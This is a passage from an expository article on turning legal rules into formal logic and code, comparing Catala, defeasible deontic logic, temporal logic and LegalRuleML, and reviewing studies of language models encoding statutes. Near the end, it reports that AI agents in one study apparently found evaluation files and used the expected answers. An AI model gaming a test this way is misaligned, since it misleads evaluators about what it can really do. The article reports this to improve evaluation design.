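- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(*g* → *t*)
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them: ¬*g* → O¬*t*
- He does not go: ¬*g*

Nothing is strange about this situation. The four sentences can all be true together, and none of them follows from the others. But the formulas produce a contradiction in three steps:

1. From O(*g* → *t*) and O*g*, the first axiom gives O*t*. Jones ought to tell them.
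2. From ¬*g* → O¬*t* and ¬*g*, ordinary if-then reasoning gives O¬*t*. Jones ought not to tell them.
3. By the axiom against conflicting duties, O*t* implies ¬O¬*t*, which contradicts step 2.

The O is outside the brackets in one conditional sentence and inside the conditional in the other. Rewriting them to have the same form doesn't work, whichever of the two forms is used.

Suppose we put the O outside the conditional in both, so that the duty not to tell becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*). This formula follows from O*g* alone. Jones goes in every acceptable world, so the condition "he does not go" is false in all of them, and a conditional with a false condition counts as true. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if Jones does not go, he burns the neighbours' house down. The formula therefore gives no information about what Jones should do if he stays at home.

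Suppose instead that the O goes inside both conditionals, so that the duty to tell becomes *g* → O*t*. This formula follows from the fact that Jones does not go, again because its condition is false. Either way, a sentence that a lawmaker wrote as a separate rule follows trivially from another statement.

Almost all logicians now accept that Chisholm was right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they disagree about the remedy. One group uses a two-place operator, O(*q* | *p*), for "*q* is obligatory given *p*". This formula is true when *q* holds in all the best worlds where *p* holds. Among the worlds where Jones stays at home, the best are those where he does not raise false hopes, so O(¬*t* | ¬*g*) is true and does not clash with O*g*.

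A conditional duty is commonly held to become a plain one only when its condition *p* is settled, meaning that the agent can no longer change it. If it were enough that *p* will happen, a man who is going to kill his mother would have a duty to kill her gently, although he could still leave her alone. James Forrester devised this example in 1984. The requirement that *p* be settled fits traffic law well. A car that is about to hit a parked van must brake. Once it has hit the van, it cannot undo the collision, so it must stop and report it.

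Other researchers attach times to duties, or separate ideal duties from actual ones. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) avoids the puzzle by treating obligations as constraints that a program can set aside in stated circumstances. Any of these approaches would work for most regulation. A notation with none of them would describe only behaviour that breaks no rules, so a machine that had already crossed the line unlawfully would get no guidance about returning to its lane.

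### The ambulance rules in full

Defeasible deontic logic combines the deontic operators with rules that other rules can override. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a *superiority relation*, written >, that ranks particular rules against each other. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses this logic to encode laws for robots and distinguishes defeasible rules from strict ones, whose conclusions always follow. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describe a version for traffic rules that also has *defeaters*, which can block a conclusion without supporting its opposite.

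*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) compares a proof in this logic to an argument. To establish a conclusion, the program needs an applicable rule that supports it. For every rule that supports the opposite conclusion, the program must then show either that the rule does not apply or that a stronger applicable rule defeats it.

Here is the ambulance case as a small rule set, invented for illustration and simpler than any country's traffic code:

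> *r1*: solid line ⇒ O¬cross
>
> *r2*: emergency vehicle approaching, free space only across the line ⇒ O cross
>
> *r2* > *r1*

In ordinary language, *r2* obliges the driver to make way. The encoding uses "cross" instead because the program detects conflicts only between a statement and its negation, and "make way" is not the negation of "do not cross". Someone has to add that making way means crossing on this stretch of road. On a road with a wide shoulder, the second condition of *r2* would fail, and another rule could require the car to pull over without touching the line.

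*Without the siren*, the facts are a solid line and free space only on the far side. Rule *r1* applies and supports O¬cross. The only opposing rule, *r2*, has an unmet condition, so the program discards it and concludes that the car must not cross.

*With the siren*, both rules apply. The program can establish O cross from *r2* because *r2* outranks the opposing rule, *r1*, so the car must cross. The program cannot also establish O¬cross from *r1*, because *r2* opposes *r1* and no stronger rule defeats *r2*, so there is no contradiction.

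When there is a siren but no priority between the rules, both rules apply and neither defeats the other. The program derives neither O cross nor O¬cross. This is safer than a contradiction, from which everything would follow, but the car gets no instruction. What it does next depends on how its engineers handle such cases. It may cross if they allow anything not proven forbidden, but if they require a proven permission before it crosses a line, it will stay in front of the ambulance.

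The same two rules can also express different countries' laws. Where the law expects the ambulance to wait, the encoder reverses the priority to *r1* > *r2*. Where the law merely excuses a driver who crosses with care, the encoder changes the conclusion of *r2* from O cross to P cross. A further exception needs no change to the existing rules:

> *r3*: oncoming traffic ⇒ O¬cross
>
> *r3* > *r2*

When there is a siren behind the car and a lorry approaching, *r3* defeats *r2* and the car stays in its lane. The main practical advantage of letting one rule defeat another is that the original rule's condition doesn't have to list every exception.

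Statutes rarely state priorities as neatly as *r2* > *r1*. Lawyers infer them from general principles: a higher authority's rule overrides a lower one's, a specific rule overrides a general one, and a later rule overrides an earlier one. These principles can conflict, for example when a new general statute contradicts an old specific one. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) reports that researchers who encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic also settled conflicts by setting priorities. Each priority records a legal judgement, and the logic cannot check whether that judgement is right.

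### Exceptions in a tax statute

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) handles exceptions differently. It presents a programming language, also called Catala, for laws that describe a calculation. The language is based on *default logic*, in which a conclusion holds unless one of its listed exceptions applies.

Their running example is section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, on profits from selling a home, where later paragraphs can change the result of the first. The first paragraph lets a seller who has owned and lived in the home for two of the past five years exclude the gain from taxable income. The next caps the exclusion at $250,000. A later one raises the cap to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions, and another cancels the exclusion for anyone who used it on a different sale in the previous two years.

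Catala turns each definition into an expression with exceptions on the left, then a condition, then a result:

> ⟨ *exceptions* | *condition* : *result* ⟩

If exactly one exception yields a value, that value is the answer. If two or more do, the program reports a conflict. If none does, the answer is the ordinary result if the condition is true, and there is no answer if it is false. For the cap, the ordinary result is $250,000 and the rule for couples is an exception worth $500,000. A single seller with a gain of $300,000 pays tax on $50,000, while a qualifying couple with the same gain pays no tax. If the programmer forgets to mark the couples' rule as an exception, both definitions apply to the couple and the program stops with an error.

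Stopping is sensible in a tax office, where an official can look at the file, but a car with a siren behind it cannot wait for that. Catala also attaches each exception to the definition it overrides, which works when a single legislature wrote both. The drone over the hospital is subject to rules from the hospital, a city and a state, none of which wrote its rules as exceptions to the others'. A separate list of priorities, as in defeasible deontic logic, is more convenient in that case.

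A programmer could still write the ambulance rules in Catala by defining "crossing" as "forbidden" with an exception that makes it "required". But these words would only be labels, because Catala doesn't link "required" to "permitted", or a broken requirement to the duties that follow from it.

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose adding operators for obligation, permission, prohibition and time to Catala. They treat a conflict error as a sign of ambiguity in the statute and an empty result as a sign of a gap. This attributes too many problems to the statute because, as Merigoux and colleagues point out, a conflict can also come from a programmer's mistake, such as the forgotten exception. A lawyer can use an error to find where to look, but still has to work out whether the statute or the code is wrong.

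### Time and distance

Many traffic rules concern how a situation changes over time. *Linear temporal logic* has operators for expressing this, and *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) calls it a widely used method for formulating traffic law. G*p* means that *p* holds at every moment from now on, X*p* means that *p* holds at the next moment, and *p* U *q* means that *p* holds until *q* does. The usual symbol for "at some moment" is F, which is unrelated to the F for "forbidden". A program checks a formula against a trajectory, which is the series of a car's past or planned positions and speeds, and returns true or false.

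German law says that the distance to the vehicle ahead must generally be large enough to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a system for checking driving decisions made by a language model, restates this rule using two predicates. It has this form:

> G( precedes(*other*, *car*) → keeps_safe_distance(*car*, *other*) )

The predicate "precedes" is true when the other vehicle is driving ahead of the car. "Keeps_safe_distance" is true when the gap between them exceeds a threshold that depends on both speeds and on the car's reaction time. The arrow limits the duty to moments when there is a vehicle in front. The G applies this conditional duty to every moment of the trajectory, so the whole formula is false if the car follows too closely at even one moment.

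Most of the legal content sits in the threshold. If *v* is the car's speed, *w* the other vehicle's speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the rate at which both can brake, elementary physics gives:

> safe distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* − *w*²/2*a*

The German rule specifies neither a reaction time nor a braking rate, so an engineer has to choose them, and a wet road would require different values. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, two vehicles travelling at 30 metres per second need a gap of 30 metres. If the one in front is travelling at 20 metres per second, the gap must be about 61 metres.

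The formula also drops the word "generally". If another driver cuts in ten metres ahead, the car behind violates the formula at once, even though it was being driven correctly. Whoever encodes the rule has to add a condition that gives the car a few seconds to reopen the gap. Plain temporal logic has no way to rank rules, so the condition has to include every exception, as in the simplest if-then rules.

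Some exceptions depend on facts missing from the formal description of the scene. *From Specifications to Behavior* (2019) formalises the Vienna Convention's rule against overtaking on the right as a forbidden sequence of positions, in which a vehicle is behind another, then to its right, then in front of it. The rule has an exception for congested traffic, but recognising congestion requires the vehicles' speeds, which the researchers had left out of their description. The exception would therefore need a separate input, such as a signal that all other vehicles are below a certain speed.

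A formula of this kind only sorts trajectories into lawful and unlawful, so it cannot help a planner choose when every available trajectory is unlawful. Suppose the code contains "never hit a parked car" and "after hitting one, stop". After a collision, the conjunction of the two rules is false whether the car stops or drives off. This is Chisholm's problem in a different notation. *Signal temporal logic*, which *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found in some earlier work, helps a little by returning a number, such as a shortfall of four metres, instead of true or false. A planner can then choose the smallest breach, but a shortfall in metres does not show whether following too closely is worse than crossing a line.

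### Definitions, powers and dates

The rules so far regulate conduct, but other legal rules define terms. For example, "A van on an urgent call with its siren on counts as an emergency vehicle" requires nothing of anyone, so nobody can break it, but *r2* would never apply without it. Lawyers call rules that define terms *constitutive* and rules that regulate conduct *prescriptive*.

A third kind of rule gives someone the power to change what others must do. A police officer who signals a driver to stop creates a duty to stop, while a passer-by who makes the same gesture does not. Having a power is different from having permission to use it. For example, a priest might break church rules by conducting a particular wedding, but the marriage could still be valid.

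Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, build this distinction into eFLINT, an executable version of the FLINT notation for lawyers. They illustrate it with an auction. Raising a hand is a physical act that counts as a bid, and when the auctioneer closes the bidding, the highest bidder acquires a duty to pay. If someone performs a prohibited act, eFLINT records a violation but still carries out the act's legal effects. If an act should have no effect without the proper authority, the person encoding the rules makes the effect conditional on that authority.

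Laws also change, and courts usually judge an event by the law that applied when it happened. If a country reverses the priority between *r1* and *r2* on 1 July, a court hearing a case in September about a crash on 30 June still needs the old priority. An encoding that contains only the current rules would give the court the wrong answer. A law can also enter into force long before it applies. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entered into force in May 2016 but applied only from May 2018. An encoding therefore has to record when a rule entered into force and when it began and ceased to apply, and software has to compare these dates with the date of the event.

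Calendar arithmetic can also be ambiguous. A period of one month from 31 January could end on the last day of February or on 1 March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes how Catala handles this. An encoder can specify which way to round where a legal source settles it. Where none does, an analysis tool tries to prove whether the choice could affect the result.

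### What the main languages can state

LegalRuleML, a format for marking up legal rules, is the broadest of the main legal languages. The standards body OASIS published it as *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) and says it covers defeasible rules, obligations and permissions, constitutive and prescriptive norms, jurisdiction, changes over time, and links between each rule and the legal text it comes from. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Legal Data Mining* (2024), it can also record several rival interpretations of a single rule.

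PROLEG is much narrower. It grew out of a Japanese theory of how judges decide civil cases when some facts remain unproven. It separates general rules from exceptions so that each side has something to prove. For example, a claimant might have to prove that a contract exists, while the defendant has to prove that it was signed under threat. If neither the threat nor its absence can be proved, the exception does not apply and the contract remains valid. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) applies PROLEG to a bank that keeps using a customer's data for marketing after the customer has withdrawn consent. The program classifies the processing as unlawful and draws a diagram of the rules and exceptions it used. According to the paper, PROLEG cannot express certain legal concepts.

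L4, developed at Singapore Management University, is a language for drafting laws and contracts. In *An NLG pipeline for a legal expert system* (2021), Listenmaa, Morris and colleagues want people to encode a rule once and use the encoding for questionnaires, consistency checks and explanations in ordinary English. The version described in *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) supports cross-references and priorities between rules but has no deontic logic.

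| Language | Exceptions and priorities | Duties and permissions | Main strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalRuleML | Yes, with override statements | Yes | Recording sources, dates, jurisdictions and rival readings |
| Catala | Yes, attached to definitions | No | Calculating taxes and benefits |
| FLINT and eFLINT | No explicit priorities | Yes, with a holder and a claimant for each duty | Powers, and actions that change the legal situation |
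| PROLEG | Yes, as exceptions to general rules | No separate operators | Burden of proof |
| L4 (2022 version) | Yes | No | Several uses from one encoding |

LegalRuleML can record almost everything in the table, but programs that share it can still draw different conclusions from the same rules. Its designers aimed to make it "logic-neutral", as OASIS put it in a tutorial, so the format records that one rule overrides another, but a separate program has to work out what follows. For example, if the ambulance rules are given without their priority, nothing follows in defeasible deontic logic, and Catala halts with an error. In eFLINT the car can commit a violation whatever it does, because crossing breaks the prohibition and staying put breaks the duty.

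Van Binsbergen and colleagues suggest building several languages on a common core. Lawyers would write rules in FLINT or a restricted form of English, and software would translate them into a small intermediate language with fixed behaviour. They have used eFLINT in eleven software systems, so the idea has had more practical testing than most. But eFLINT still lacks explicit priorities, and neither of its two implementations can report how a fact came to be true. The car would need both features, because it has to rank two duties and then explain what it did.

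*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that rules-as-code projects developed their own languages and frameworks, such as Catala and OpenFisca, instead of using general rule standards. The French public finance administration has since used Catala to code parts of its tax law. LegalRuleML, by contrast, became a standard with four statements of use, all from researchers or research organisations. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) notes that the best way to solve a problem in this field has often been to create a new language. This is partly because a new language can leave out features that would cause problems. Catala's designers excluded general recursion, which tax law does not need, so a benefits calculation cannot run forever.

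A single logic for tax, contracts and traffic therefore looks unlikely, but cars do not need to reason about tax or family benefits. For traffic alone, manufacturers and authorities could agree on defeasible rules, a shared list of predicates such as "precedes", and a fixed treatment of unresolved conflicts. HSML does not yet specify how to treat such conflicts, because the working group behind the Spatial Web standard left legal inference to existing frameworks. Manufacturers could still use different notations internally. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares formal versions of a law by the decisions they encode. A road authority could do the same by testing each car on every combination of the siren, the solid line and the oncoming lorry, then comparing the answers.

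## Turning legal text into formal rules and checking the result

Before a road authority can compare the cars' answers, someone has to turn its traffic code into rules. The encoder selects the provisions relevant to the question, labels the obligations, conditions and exceptions in them, and writes the rules. The rules then need testing, and updating whenever the law changes. Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. An encoder who overlooks the provision on emergency vehicles can write rules that are consistent but don't require a car to make way for an ambulance.

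Provisions are easy to overlook because related rules are often far apart. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studies the Korean rules on which companies count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. An encoder needs at least five provisions to work out whether a company had this status on a given date. They come from a statute, a government decree, the decree's annexes and its *addenda*, closing articles that state when and to whom an amendment applies.

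### How far people agree

Van Dijck and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, measured how consistently people label legal text. They drew 200 provisions at random from EU regulations and paid eight third-year law students to label them. Each student labelled only some kinds of element, because students made more mistakes when they had to look for everything at once. The students trained for more than ten rounds, and the team revised its guidelines until differing interpretations of them no longer explained the remaining disagreements. Two or three students then labelled each provision independently. They were then told where they disagreed, but not what the others had chosen, and could revise their labels.

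A plain percentage of agreement would be misleading, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. The usual scores correct for this:

> score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For obligations, the students' first labels agreed 85% of the time. The published score of 0.69 implies that chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement, since (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.69. By a common rule of thumb, a score of 0.80 is reliable and 0.67 is enough for tentative conclusions.

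| Element | First labels | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Permissions | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Prohibitions | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Powers | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Exceptions | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Conditions of if-then rules | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Consequences of if-then rules | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The score for powers is low even though the students agreed 89% of the time. Powers were so rare that students who left nearly every passage unmarked would have agreed about 85% of the time anyway.

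Some disagreements came from ambiguity in the law itself. One reader may take "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework" as an obligation on the states, and another as a power to make rules for others. Both readings are sensible, but they lead to different encodings. A program that encodes only the obligation can detect a state's failure to act, but it has no basis for treating the state's new rules as binding.

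Other disagreements arose because the experiment showed the students only one provision at a time. When a sentence allowed companies to keep selling stock labelled before 12 November 2013, the students could not check whether it was an exception to a general ban. Lawyers who could read the whole regulation would probably do better.

The scores also measure agreement on labels, which matters less than agreement on results. One EU provision requires an agency to levy annual fees "for every biocidal product" that the Union has authorised. Students could mark those words as a condition or as part of the consequence, and programs based on either choice could calculate the same fee. But a missed exception will change the result for everyone it covers.

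Finally, one of the researchers reviewed the remaining conflicts and corrected labels that seemed to break the guidelines. The score for obligations jumped to 0.89. Van Dijck and his colleagues doubt that figure because the reviewer had probably replaced the students' interpretations with his own. Any training data corrected by a single expert may have the same problem.

Programmers can disagree about how to apply even a numerical rule, such as a speed limit. For the 2013 conference paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute. They then asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of the speed limits, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*. The resulting programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. One choice behind this spread, described in the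 team's own article, *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), was whether to treat each reading above the limit as a separate offence or count an unbroken run of them as one. Police officers with speed guns rarely face this choice because they cannot follow a car continuously. Results varied less among programmers who worked from a legally reviewed specification, but they still varied.

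According to Bae, a 2021 study by Witt and colleagues found that even legally trained coders encoded the Australian Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on its key terms. The researchers developed this finding into a method for validating encodings in 2023. A single team can agree on terms beforehand, but two car makers that encode the same traffic code separately will not have done so. A common notation such as HSML would let each company read the other's encoding and find the differences, but it would not prevent them. The case for a single official encoding is therefore stronger than the case for a single language.

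### From classifiers to language models

Minkova, Chakravarthy and van Dijck (2023), in *Low-Resource Deontic Modality Classification in EU Legislation*, tried to automate the labelling by training neural networks on the students' labels for the 200 provisions. Their best classifier reached a macro F1 score of 0.62. A label's F1 score combines two proportions: how often the classifier is right when it applies the label, and how many of the passages that should have the label it finds. The macro score is the average of the labels' F1 scores, with rare labels counting as much as common ones.

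Accuracy alone looked much better, at up to 91%. But in one test set, 141 of the 193 passages were obligations, so a program that labelled everything an obligation would have been 73% accurate. LEGAL-BERT, a language model pre-trained on legal documents, was 90% accurate on that set but identified none of the powers, prohibitions or rights. A traffic code encoded with it might therefore have omitted the ban on crossing the solid line.

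Newer language models can skip the labels and write the formal rules directly. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested this on the solid white line, using twenty rules that German courts had derived from the road marking. One forbids drivers on a road with a solid line to use the oncoming lane when overtaking. Their prompt asks the model first to identify who is acting, what the action is, and whether the rule forbids, requires or permits it. The model then describes the scene, including facts the rule leaves out, such as that the line separates opposing traffic. Finally, it converts the description into Prolog and presents the result with a short explanation.

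With this method, GPT-4.1 translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly, compared with 12 when it translated directly from ordinary English with examples and 11 when it started from restricted English. A gain of three rules out of twenty is small, and the model was already old by the time of publication. The errors are more informative. All three methods failed on a rule that a driver must not begin overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The model tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition. It also failed to rank conflicting rules consistently, which is necessary to decide what the car behind the solid line should do when the ambulance arrives.

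*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* describes how researchers used ChatGPT-5 to find the articles related to Article 6 of the GDPR, draft if-then rules and convert them into Prolog. Lawyers and PROLEG specialists then reviewed the output. The study gives no accuracy score, but it lists the mistakes. The GDPR's article on consent lists "inter alia" one factor to consider: whether a company makes a service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. The model dropped "inter alia" and wrote a rule under which this factor alone makes consent invalid. It also missed two related articles, on automated decisions and on transfers of data abroad.

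One of the listed mistakes is debatable. The model limited a person's "vital interest" to life and physical integrity, and the reviewers objected that private property can also be a vital interest. But the prompt had told the model to consult the GDPR's explanatory recitals, which refer to an interest "essential for the life" of a person and mention physical integrity. Although the reviewers may be right, they were comparing the model's interpretation with their own.

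In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) measured how often such translations give the right answer. The reference was a set of 95 decision models behind a Dutch government website where people check whether a project, such as a wind turbine, needs a permit or a notification. Each model consists of linked tables that turn answers to questions into a legal result. Graus had GPT-5.1 recreate all 95 from the legal text, using four versions of the prompt and running each five times, for 1,900 generations in total.

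Two versions of the prompt included the list of questions and possible results from the government's own model, which made the generated models much more similar in structure to the originals. Labels showing who does what to whom helped far less. Supplying the questions also let Graus run both models on the same inputs for 58 of the 95, using 13,080 combinations of answers. On average, the results matched for 51–53% of these combinations.

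That is a weak result, because 34 of the 58 models only answer yes or no, and random guessing would be right half the time on those. The match rate for those 34 was about 60%. Results also varied widely between runs, which the average doesn't show. When the prompt contained both kinds of help, at least one of the five runs matched the government's version completely for 19 of the 58 models. But an office without a reference model would not know which run to keep. Graus also switched off GPT-5.1's reasoning to keep the output in the required format, so the experiment probably understates what GPT-5.1 could do.

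The tax study by Han, Takashima and colleagues (October 2026), in *Law and Order*, shows much better results with newer models. It uses US tax forms and their official instructions. A language model writes a small function for each box on a form, and software runs the functions on sample tax returns from a free tax program. When a box has the wrong value, the model rewrites that box's function. The final test uses returns that accountants wrote independently and the system has not seen.

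The table shows the percentage of returns with every box correct. "Direct" means a single translation with no repair. "General" repair gives the model feedback on the whole program, and "by box" is the method just described.

| Model and tax year | Direct | General repair | Repair by box |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, 2025 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6, 2024 | 100.0 | 86.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2025 | 52.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
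| Claude Opus 5.5, 2024 | 92.2 | 76.5 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium), 2025 | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium), 2024 | 29.4 | 72.5 | 35.3 |

Han and colleagues emphasise that their system scored 100%, while the best model without it scored 66%. That model, GPT-6, scored 66% when it filled in tax returns without first writing a program. When it did write one, it scored 95% or 100% before any repair, so most of the gain came from writing a program. Repair helped weaker models more, but unevenly. In 2024, an error in a single box, the refund amount, made most of GPT-5.5's returns wrong. General repair made two of the three models worse that year.

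Translating tax forms is easier than translating statutes because the officials who wrote the forms have already selected the provisions, settled most of the interpretation and divided the calculation into steps. Nobody has done this for the rule on making way for an ambulance. GPT-6's result therefore suggests that language models can do the programming once somebody has done the legal work. A road authority that published its traffic code in the style of tax instructions might get similar results.

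### Errors that give no warning

Some translation errors are obvious because the program crashes or Catala reports that two definitions conflict. Others are *silent errors*, where the code runs and looks right but encodes a different rule. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) found silent errors in GPT-4's translations of three out of four sentences. The model dates from January 2024 and four sentences are too few to estimate an error rate, but one of the translations shows how a silent error can go unnoticed.

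The rule that GPT-4 had to translate requires a secretary to note in the manager's agenda anything the manager has a duty to do. On the third attempt, GPT-4 produced code with this structure:

Managers must attend meetings, review reports and conduct evaluations. The predicate *manager_is_obliged*(person, action) is true if the action is one of these duties. If it is true, the secretary must write the action down.

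The second line takes a person as an input but never uses it, so anyone can trigger the secretary's duty as long as the action is on the list. GPT-4 had written a suitable test, in which Dave reviews reports and Laura is the secretary. In a comment beside the test, GPT-4 wrote that Laura should have no obligation because Dave is not a manager, but the program printed that she had one.

Wiles read this output and accepted the code, and noticed the contradiction only while preparing the paper more than two years later. The expected answer was in a comment, which the computer ignores. A test that automatically compared the expected answer with the actual one would have failed at once.

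A traffic encoding could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the condition "emergency vehicle approaching" takes a vehicle as its input but only checks whether a siren is nearby. The car would pass tests with an ambulance behind it and with no siren, but it would also cross the solid line for a fire engine on a parallel street.

### What test cases miss

The most common way to check an encoding is to run test cases. Someone describes a situation, decides what the law requires in it, and compares that answer with the program's. Testing is necessary because reviewers can't reliably judge an encoding by how its diagram looks. Graus found that a generated model for wind-turbine noise closely resembled the government's but agreed with it in only 30% of scenarios, while a generated model for alarm systems agreed with the government's in every scenario despite having two decision steps instead of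 nine.

A test can only reveal errors in the parts of the program it runs. Programmers measure how much of a program the tests run by counting *branches*, the alternative paths it can take at each condition. In the tax study by Han and colleagues, the 51 test returns for 2024 covered 98.6% of the boxes but only 73.1% of the branches. More than a quarter of the branches could therefore have contained errors without lowering GPT-6's perfect score. Like the ambulance behind the solid line, the cases these untested branches handle are likely to be unusual, such as a rare filing status.

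For some programs, researchers can go further and prove that two versions agree on every possible input. Han and colleagues had an AI coding agent attempt this for 50 boxes, comparing functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with the reference versions. The agent proved 43 equivalent and found inputs that produced different results for the other seven. Six of the seven were errors by Opus 5.5, so silent errors persisted after the models of 2024. The seventh was an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions. An ordinary test based on that reference would have marked the correct answer as wrong.

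### Searching for cases where encodings disagree

Most laws have no reference version to compare against. An alternative is to have several people or models encode the same provision and search for situations in which the encodings give different answers. Take two encodings of the ambulance rule:

> A: the car must cross if there is a siren behind it and free space only across the line.
>
> B: the car must cross if there is a siren behind it, free space only across the line, and no oncoming traffic.

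A program called a *solver* can search for a combination of facts *x* for which A(*x*) and B(*x*) differ. Here it would return a siren, free space only across the line, and an oncoming lorry. It would leave out the weather and the car's colour, since they make no difference. A lawyer can then decide what the law requires in that situation without reading either program.

In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair applied this to ten EU provisions, each encoded by nine language models. Real encodings rarely use the same conditions, so another language model first had to match their concepts. The researchers checked that the matching was consistent from run to run, but had no expert standard for judging whether it was correct. Among pairs of encodings that shared enough concepts for a meaningful comparison, only about half gave the same answer to every combination of facts.

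One disagreement concerned the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices. In the test scenario, a fictional company sells the police a system that infers people's race from their faces. The encodings by four models prohibited the system and those by four others did not, because they interpreted an exception for law enforcement differently. Legal commentators also disagree about what that clause means. In such a case, the search has found a question that a court or legislature would have to settle, and changing the code to remove the disagreement would mean choosing one interpretation.

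Other disagreements came from plain mistakes. EU consumer law protects people against unfair terms they had no chance to negotiate. One model's encoding required a company both to have drafted the term in advance and to be unable to prove that it was negotiated, when either should have been enough. This encoding and one that disagreed with it also both treated advance drafting as the definition of a term that was not negotiated, although the law gives it only as one example. Comparing encodings for differences cannot reveal an error they share. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may well share more errors than human encoders who work separately.

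### Comparing encodings with real decisions

All these checks compare an encoding with someone's interpretation of the law, whether a lawyer's, a programmer's or another model's. Bae instead compared encodings with records of what happened. Listed companies in Korea state in their annual reports whether they are small or medium-sized. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements from 1,677 companies for the financial years 2015 to 2023, and wrote a program that applies the law to each company's accounts to determine its status.

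In 2015 the country began to judge companies by their revenue instead of their capital and number of employees. An addendum let companies that qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018. Lawyers call this a *transitional provision*, a rule for moving from the old law to the new. It is a good test of an encoding because a program with only the new criteria will look complete but give wrong answers for several years. Including the addendum in Bae's program raised its agreement with the companies' statements from 83–86% to 89–90% in the three years when the addendum mattered.

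The records also helped with a dispute about what the addendum means. Companies that outgrow the limits normally keep their status for a three-year grace period, but the addendum excludes the companies it covers from this grace period. Under one reading, the exclusion ends with the addendum, so a company could begin its grace period in April 2018. Under the stricter reading, the company never gets a grace period. The readings give different answers for 189 of the statements, and 130 of these fit the stricter reading.

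That is useful evidence, because companies that reported losing the status were giving up benefits and had a reason to check the rule, but only a court could settle what the law means. The evidence was also fragile, since the split between the readings was nearly even until Bae corrected errors in the software that extracted the statements from the reports.

Bae then had language models write the program. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the right provisions, its programs agreed with Bae's own on 98.9% of cases but with the companies' statements on only 89.0%, about the same as Bae's program (89.1%). Gemini had reproduced Bae's reading almost perfectly, including where that reading did not match practice. Grading Gemini's programs against the hand-written one would therefore give an error rate of about 1%, while grading them against the companies' statements suggests about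 11%.

The gap overstates the number of legal mistakes, partly because companies assess their own status and some get it wrong. Bae's program also leaves out a requirement that a company be independent of larger business groups, and this omission seemed to explain about a third of the disagreements in a sample. A program that omits a legal requirement still gives wrong answers, whatever the reason for the omission, and comparing it with another program that omits the same requirement will not reveal the error.

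Most of the cases were easy. Gemini's programs matched 86.6% of the companies' statements even when it received no legal text and had to rely on its training. Only about 12% of the cases involved a company within 20% of its revenue limit, where a small error in the rule could change the result. An overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well an encoding handles the difficult cases, which need a separate score.

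Bae also had to withdraw a first round of tests after finding the names of evaluation files in 33 of its 78 logs. In that round, a model given no legal text named the correct revenue limit every time. After Bae isolated the model from the files, it named the correct limit only 60% of the time on the same cases. Anyone who uses AI agents to encode laws should keep the expected answers out of the agents' reach, because otherwise a good score may only show that the agents found the answers.

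Encoded traffic and airspace rules can also be checked against records of past decisions. The hospital with the helicopter pad, for example, could log the requests its employee approved or refused by telephone, then apply the encoded norms to each one. Where the results differ from the employee's decisions, either the encoding lacks something the employee knew or the employee made a mistake. This check would take little work, and the hospital could do it before letting the software answer any drone. It would be harder for a car maker, because court decisions about making way for ambulances mostly concern drivers who crashed or were fined.

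### Keeping the encoding current

Encoding an amendment can require more than replacing a number. When Bae applied Korea's higher 2025 revenue limits to earlier years, agreement with the companies' statements rose only from 85.3% to 85.8%. The addendum made a much larger difference in the years it covered. Traffic law has similar provisions, which often exempt older vehicles from new equipment rules. An encoding that applied the new rules to every car would classify some legal cars as illegal.

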